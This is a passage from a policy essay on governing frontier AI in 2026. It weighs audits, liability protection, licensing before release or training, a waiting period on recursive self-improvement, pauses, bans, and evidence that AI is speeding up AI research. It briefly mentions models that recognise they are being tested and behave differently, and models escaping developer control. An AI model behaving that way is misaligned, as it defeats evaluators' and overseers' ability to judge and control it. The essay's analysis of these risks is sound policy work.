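Now that the legal presumption is gone, developers in California have little reason to volunteer for audits. An audit may help them in court if the results are good, but it could be used as evidence against them if the results are bad.

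Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit requirement begins in January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. Connecticut has chosen a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them.

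The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is much weaker. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord is consistent with what House Speaker Mike Johnson and Sacks had both said two weeks earlier, that the companies should handle safety themselves (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

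| | Status at the end of 2026 | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's 2025 framework | Proposal | Voluntary |
| Ball's 2026 essay | Proposal | Voluntary or compulsory |
| Google's white paper | Proposal | Voluntary |
| California's SB 813 | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Compulsory from January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Compulsory for the largest developers |
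| White House accord | Signed | Promised, but unenforceable |

### Whether auditors would be strict

An auditor has a reason to go easy on a developer it depends on for income. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this is the main flaw in current plans, since developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, makes the same complaint from the sceptics' side and compares IVOs to credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid those agencies to grade mortgage securities, and many that received top grades later collapsed.

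Ball would deter lenient auditing by punishing the auditor's customers. If a company causes major harm because its auditor was careless, the commission can revoke the auditor's licence, and every other company that used that auditor loses its legal protection too. Careful developers would therefore avoid an auditor with a bad reputation.

How well this works depends on the odds of getting caught. Suppose, for illustration, that the protection is worth $100 million a year to a developer and a lenient auditor saves it $20 million a year. The developer gains by choosing the lenient auditor unless the chance of revocation is above 20% a year. If it could get a new certificate elsewhere within three months, it would risk only $25 million of protection, and the chance would have to be above 80% to deter it.

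Government may also hesitate to revoke the licence of an auditor that most of the industry uses. In accounting, the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal left four large firms. When prosecutors found in 2005 that one of them, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters, they settled with it, and many observers thought they did so for fear of leaving only three.

Changing who picks and pays the auditor is probably a better remedy. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Auditors whom the factories hired tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and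 the factories they inspected polluted less. The rechecking might help less with AI, because a judgement about whether a model is safe is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

Brundage and colleagues recommend looking urgently for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has supervised American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The Institute for Law and AI essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. This gives insurers a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but less reason to prevent a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover, the kind safety advocates worry about most.

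### Whose standards, and whose experts

In his 2026 essay, Ball calls it a "legitimate criticism" that auditors would only check companies against the companies' own rules. An auditor could truthfully report that xAI complies with a framework that promises almost nothing. He replies that nobody knows how to write an excellent standard yet and that the leading developers are best placed to write a good one. As auditors learned from working inside several companies, they could agree on better practices, and either they or a government agency might eventually write a common standard.

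That is a reasonable start, but the worst frameworks might not improve unless somebody has the power to reject them. The FRONTIER Act would go further than Ball's starting point. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), its IVOs would judge whether a company's framework actually keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to apply industry best practice and choose their own tests.

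An audit against a company's own framework can still be useful. In OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over ambiguous wording, an auditor with access to the company's records could have found out how staff had been interpreting the wording before anyone complained.

Few people could do this work well. The consultancy SmarterX reports that Paul Roetzer, who runs it, guesses the United States has at most about 500 top AI researchers and asks who would audit AI companies instead of working in them. If ten developers each needed ten such people on an audit team, auditing would take a fifth of the total. Some of the work needs other specialists, such as security experts to check how a company guards its models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that fees from AI companies could pay for evaluators whom a government budget can't afford.

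The people who know AI companies best have often worked for them and may still own their shares. Ball suggests making auditors sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards of private governance bodies, and limiting how many of their staff come from the industry. Brundage and colleagues would require waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Each safeguard makes auditors more independent but reduces the already small number of candidates.

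### Legal protection and Leicht's criticisms

Ball defends the protection from lawsuits by comparing AI to the telephone network. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. He expects AI to become as basic to society as the telephone, and argues that a company responsible for every misuse of it would be paying for most of what goes wrong in the world. He notes that industries with this kind of protection are often among the most heavily regulated, and he proposes private governance as the way to regulate AI.

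The comparison is imperfect because a phone company doesn't teach the caller how to commit fraud. The protection would also leave the virus's victims worse off than they are now, since the attacker has no money. Ball points out that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But that scheme pays people who give up the usual lawsuit, and his framework includes no compensation fund.

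He would accept weaker versions. For example, the protection could stop at $500 million of damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise. Weaker protection leaves victims with more rights but gives developers less reason to join.

Leicht likes Ball's general approach but doubts that it would work when it mattered most. A developer that expected to change the world, and so had little fear of lawsuits, could opt out. Government would then need the power and expertise to step in before release. Leicht worries that if private bodies did the routine work, government would either let its own expertise decline or pay to duplicate theirs.

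He also expects national security concerns to interfere with audits. Officials might exempt favoured developers on the grounds that private auditors can't be trusted with secrets, while those developers' rivals would still have to pay for audits. Or officials might require such expensive security from auditors that few could enter the market, and the government would in effect choose which auditors survived.

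Leicht's remaining criticism is that developers would volunteer mainly to escape lawsuits, so legislators who wanted the system to work would have a reason to keep tort law frightening. Ball replied in a comment that he "rejects the casino" of seemingly random awards. Leicht answered that the plan still depends on those awards, because the threat of facing them again makes developers join.

Ball's 2026 essay would meet some of these objections, though Ball doesn't present it as a reply to Leicht. If certification were compulsory, a developer couldn't opt out, and the system wouldn't depend on the fear of lawsuits. Ball also says national security agencies should keep testing models, which would preserve some expertise inside government. The essay doesn't explain how to stop officials from exempting a favoured developer.

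### Whether a model has to wait

Sacks made his "DMV" remark in August 2026 about proposals for a FINRA-style body, which he blamed on Amodei and Hassabis. He said the body would not really be self-regulating, because it would report to government and approve models before release. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him predicting "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", which he thought would help China. He called even a voluntary scheme a "Trojan horse", because he expected Congress to make its standards compulsory later and apply them to open models too (Benzinga, 2026).

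Kahn replies that safety rules haven't stopped San Francisco from having more than 3,000 restaurants. This is a good answer to the charge that regulation always destroys competition. It doesn't address the complaint about queues, because a restaurant needs a permit to open and must pass inspections, but doesn't need approval for each new dish.

Ball's auditors would work in much the same way. They would examine a company once a year or continuously, and the company could release new models without waiting for them. If they found a serious problem, the company could lose its certificate and the benefits that came with it. The body Sacks describes would have to approve each model before its release. Ball objects to that kind of approval as strongly as Sacks does, and sees independent audits as a way for government to address real dangers without controlling releases.

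Sacks and Ball disagree about which institutions would leave developers waiting to release models. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that Sacks praised President Trump's June 2026 order on testing models because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system. Ball said the order had created one in practice. Sacks trusted the wording of the order but not the promise that a FINRA-style body would remain voluntary. Ball is more hopeful about auditors than about officials with informal power over releases.

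Both have reason to worry about what audits could become. If certification were compulsory, as Ball allows, a company that lost its certificate might have to withdraw all its models at once. Even under a voluntary system, banks might refuse to use a new model until an auditor had checked it, and developers would again have to wait. Stout adds that IVOs need government licences and access to private systems, so in his view they reorganise state oversight more than they replace it. He prefers clear rules against specific misuses, and perhaps identity checks for people who want the most dangerous capabilities.

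Safety advocates have the opposite worry, that audits would do too little. If audits happen once a year and releases are spread evenly, a new model will be on the market for an average of six months before the next audit. By Ball's own account, that is longer than most models stay at the frontier. Continuous audits would shorten the gap, but an auditor who found a danger the day before release could still only warn the company, unless the law gave someone the power to block the release.

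## Licences, pauses and speed limits

An auditor who can only warn a developer leaves the company to decide whether to release its model. Sceptics object most strongly to proposals that would take such decisions away from companies. The mildest of these proposals would require official approval before a release. Others would require approval before training, limit the use of AI in AI research, pause development, or ban superintelligence.

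### Approval before release

Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill of November 2026 would create something close to one. Dario Amodei makes a broader case in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. His remedy borrows from the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of aircraft. According to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), outside testers would check every frontier model above a compute threshold for dangers involving hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block an unsafe release.

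Approval before release would be easier to enforce than the stricter proposals, since a company can't sell a model to the public in secret. Sceptics doubt that officials can judge a general-purpose model, or that they would use a veto only for safety. Ball made both points when Max Tegmark compared AI to medicines.

A drug company asks for permission to sell a particular molecule as a treatment for a particular disease. The molecule stays the same after approval, and researchers can count how many patients get better in a trial. An AI developer sells the same model to programmers, lawyers and schoolchildren, and may update it a few weeks later. Drug regulators also approve products without foreseeing every use, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other diseases. But those patients have a doctor to judge the unusual use, and most people who use a chatbot have no one to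 do that for them.

Aircraft engineers also know how metal cracks and how often pumps break, so they can estimate how often a fault that would destroy an airliner will occur. They aim to keep any such fault rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can produce a comparable estimate of the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which an aircraft can't do.

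Even a mature approval system can miss a new kind of fault. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. Flight-control software that reacted to a faulty sensor later helped cause two crashes that killed 346 people. The case can support a sceptic's view that official approval gives false comfort, or a safety advocate's view that the testers should not work for the manufacturer.

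The comparison holds best for narrow dangers. Testers can measure whether a model helps a novice grow a virus more than a textbook does, and legislators could set a limit on that help. Loss of control has no accepted measure, as some safety advocates admit. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, responding to Amodei's latest proposals in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), says that contested judgement calls look unavoidable given the current state of the science. He still wants government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. He and Ball agree that officials would partly be guessing, but disagree about whether that is worse than letting the companies guess.

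### Approval before training, and Amodei's five principles

A regulator would have no model to test before training starts, so it would have to judge the developer's plans, safeguards and earlier models. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei came to support giving government this power.

Amodei (2026) published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He wrote that he knew the harm delay can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he had concluded that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

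The second essay followed on 30 November. In it, Amodei proposes five principles for a law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time it began to train the model or use it internally. It would also publicly disclose serious incidents attributed to the model.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would carry out mandatory tests. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but would have to follow a defined administrative process.
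3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with "roughly employee-like access" would judge whether a company's safety practices were adequate and check that they worked as described.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI).** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer.
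5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that an agency such as CAISI, the government's testing centre, would set the thresholds in the fifth principle. The essay suggests no values for them. The waiting period would not apply to safety work. Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of tort liability.

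Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would have overridden state laws on these subjects. Charlie Bullock, who had thought that draft reasonable, said in response to the new essay that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes.

Officials would need to know about each large training run before it began to enforce approval before training. The data centres used for these runs are hard to hide, and embedded evaluators could report what a company planned to do in them. Sceptics reject the premise that anyone can foresee the dangers of a model that doesn't exist yet. Blocking training also sacrifices more than blocking release, because nobody finds out what the model would have been good for.

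Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected to the whole plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects the incumbents to write the rules. Amodei does ask for a process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which partly answers the objection. But the Commerce Department had suspended the best model from Amodei's own company that June with little explanation, so he has reason to spell out the process.

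Several safety advocates thought the principles were too easy to evade. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk assessments but can't see how to write the requirement so that an unwilling company couldn't game it. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one. He also says the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have not received the full access the companies promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Lifland supports the first three principles but would replace the fifth with a cap on the computation companies may use for AI research. An inspector could check this cap without deciding whether a model is safe enough, though someone would still have to decide which computation counts as research.

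### What a waiting period adds

Companies already use AI in AI research, and Amodei doesn't want to stop them. For years, Anthropic's models have helped make calculations on its chips more efficient and write code that filters training data. He fears that a model will build its successor, and that model the next, without people intervening or understanding what is happening. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction from getting out of control.

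Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the rule as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The model can still do safety and security work.

How much a wait delays progress depends on what the researchers do in the meantime. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build each new model, using its latest model throughout. If all work on the next model stops during a 60-day wait, each model takes 240 days, and the developer produces three models in two years instead of four.

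But researchers would probably carry on with the previous model. If the new one makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *W* days costs *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. The last column assumes that research is 1.5 times as fast with the new model:

| Length of wait | Delay if work stops | Delay if work continues with the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's rule) | 14 days | about 5 days |
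| 60 days | 60 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 30 days |

If the new model speeds research up by only 10%, even the 60-day wait sets research back by less than a week. The rule has little effect while AI helps only modestly, and more effect as the improvement from one model to the next grows. It also limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. A 60-day wait allows only about six successive models a year, each helping to build the next, however fast research becomes. Anthropic's 14-day rule could allow 26.

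Lifland's team ran the proposals through its forecasting model and estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's rule would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording it would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

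Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's team thinks this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Both Amodei and Lifland's team may be right, since the delay could hurt Anthropic's business considerably without slowing the field much.

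A legal waiting period would be hard to enforce from outside, because a breach would look like ordinary office work. Evaluators inside the company would have to check which model was helping with which project, and decide whether a fix to a training program counted as safety work or capability work. The public would lose little, however, because the company could sell the new model to everyone else during the wait. Sceptics who care most about delayed benefits therefore have less reason to oppose this rule than a licence. Those who reject it mostly doubt that runaway self-improvement will happen, or expect a foreign developer to ignore the rule.

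Olle Häggström wanted to go much further and stop AI development. He had compared it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the 14-day rule shows that he should have written 85 instead of 50.

### Pauses and bans

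Lifland and his colleagues would also pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. They think making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

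Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show whether China is his real objection or he would want to keep building anyway.

Inspectors could probably verify a short pause at known data centres, but sceptics mainly dispute what would happen afterwards. Anton Leicht, who has criticised Ball's plans for private auditors, is open to slowing AI down but thinks a pause would be a blunder. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he worries that development would later resume from a worse position. A pause works only if people use the time well and competitors don't use it better, and sceptics doubt that either condition would hold.

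The strictest proposal is a bill from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence permanently. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement also called for a prohibition, but would have lifted it if scientists and the public were satisfied. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote after Amodei's second essay, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

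Any such ban has to define superintelligence before anybody has seen it. If the definition depends on what a finished system can do, officials may discover a breach only after the dangerous system exists. If it depends on computation, more efficient training will undermine it, as it does any compute threshold. The ban would also have to be permanent and cover every country capable of building such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that superintelligence is a coherent target. Ball does, but fears the authority a government would need to enforce the ban. Techno-optimists generally object that a ban would give up the benefits of superintelligence along with the danger.

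### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to The AI Daily Brief, it argues that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world has no way to deliberately slow this down. The signatories asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI research.

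The letter asks only for preparations for future coordination, not for anyone to slow down now, a point Mowshowitz stresses while endorsing it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Leicht explains that a pause halts development and later restarts it, whereas pacing means choosing a speed, faster when security and public institutions are keeping up and slower when they are not. He adds that nobody yet knows how to pace development, which lets opponents attack supporters for things they don't want and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive.

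Ball appears to have signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the public signatory list, saved on the day of publication, includes "Dean W. Ball — Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI". The copy has 1,134 signatures, nearly half of them from Anthropic employees. It also lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

Ball's signature is weaker evidence that he changed his mind than it may seem. The letter was for employees of frontier companies, and he had been one for three weeks. He had already called for caution about recursive self-improvement in June, and had long accepted that government should prepare for rare catastrophes. Someone can also support developing the means to slow AI down while opposing every current proposal to use them. Still, a sceptic who feared any new government power over AI would probably not have signed, because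 governments that have these tools may use them.

Ball's employer, OpenAI, went further in public four months later. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of humanity's future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before they passed each threshold. The first would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's capability partly by its perplexity, a score for how accurately it predicts the next piece of text.

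Brockman's position was notable because he had helped to fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants light regulation. But OpenAI's plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role. Sceptics who distrust officials may therefore prefer it, though those who fear cartels have reason to dislike it, because a few large companies would jointly decide how good their products may become.

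Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed Amodei's first essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington called it a hoax. Some accelerationists see a case for pacing, which Rao (2026) sums up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

### How the Institute for Progress would prepare

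Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster innovation, have tried to work out what the employees' letter should mean in practice. They wrote their essay for the newsletter of the economics writer Noah Smith. Smith says in his introduction that he loves AI technology but sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses.

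Fist and Khan call slowing AI down a "drastic step", but they take the prospect of automated AI research seriously and see three dangers in it. Attackers could gain new abilities before defenders could prepare, models could improve faster than a company's means of controlling them, and one company could get far ahead of everyone else by using models that the public can't buy. They also expect that frightened politicians would act badly if there were no plan, and cite a recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would have slowed medical and commercial uses of AI along with the dangerous research.

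If pacing ever becomes necessary, they want government first to specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and then to encourage companies to move people and computing power from that research into safety work, defences and useful applications. They say this need not slow innovation overall, since a researcher who isn't speeding up AI research could build tools for biology instead. This is plausible for computing power, which can run almost anything, but less so for investment, because investors may put less money into AI if the law closes off the most profitable line of research.

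For now they recommend measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated, including more transparency about automated research, more expertise inside government, better technology for verifying agreements and stronger defences. They also want to extend America's lead over China to give it time to work on safety. A reader asked how that fits with moving resources away from building more capable models. The two goals are compatible only if the lead comes from chips, security and export controls, because a lead gained through faster AI research would bring the danger closer.

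### Whether evidence on self-improvement is the main crux

Fist and Khan support pacing only if AI research becomes automated enough to be dangerous, so their position depends on evidence, some of which has existed for a while. They cite an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which the company's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that the "workforces" of frontier companies would grow to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of them AI systems, and that almost all of this would happen out of public view. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

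The best outside evidence came in November. Staff from METR, which tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it.

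METR's estimate is so uncertain that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the organisation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the benchmarks behind the estimate use tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress on real work. Employees estimated that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

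Safety advocates disagreed about how surprising this was. Mowshowitz had expected it and changed his views only slightly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

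The report shouldn't trouble Narayanan and Kapoor much yet. They have conceded that true RSI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, but research in which AI assists people falls short of that. They also expect the main bottlenecks to lie outside AI companies, where METR did not look. The evidence matters more to Ball, who already believed that AI would automate much of AI research and mainly disputed how sudden and how dangerous this would be.

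Evidence on recursive self-improvement (RSI) matters least to people whose objection is to government. If RSI were a year away, Le Pogam would have more reason to worry about who controlled the regulator, since the regulator would control something more valuable. The evidence also doesn't settle disputes among people who expect RSI soon. Amodei and Lifland both expect it soon but disagree about a pause, because Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take much longer than Amodei expects. Disputes over a waiting period therefore depend mainly on evidence about RSI, as do the views of cautious supporters of preparation such as Fist and Khan. Disputes over licences depend more on trust in officials, and disputes over pauses depend more on how hard alignment is and what China would do.

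Fist and Khan think specific thresholds could help people with different forecasts compromise. Someone who thinks AI will never do most AI research alone should expect to lose little by agreeing now to a rule that applies only if it does. To write such a rule, legislators need to know how much of the research AI is doing, and the companies hold that information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the evidence could show other developers how to go faster.

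Companies could avoid giving rivals that roadmap by reporting confidentially to government. Mowshowitz notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants companies to report how much of the research process they have automated. Officials would then know whether a company had reached a threshold, but the public would have to rely on what officials said.
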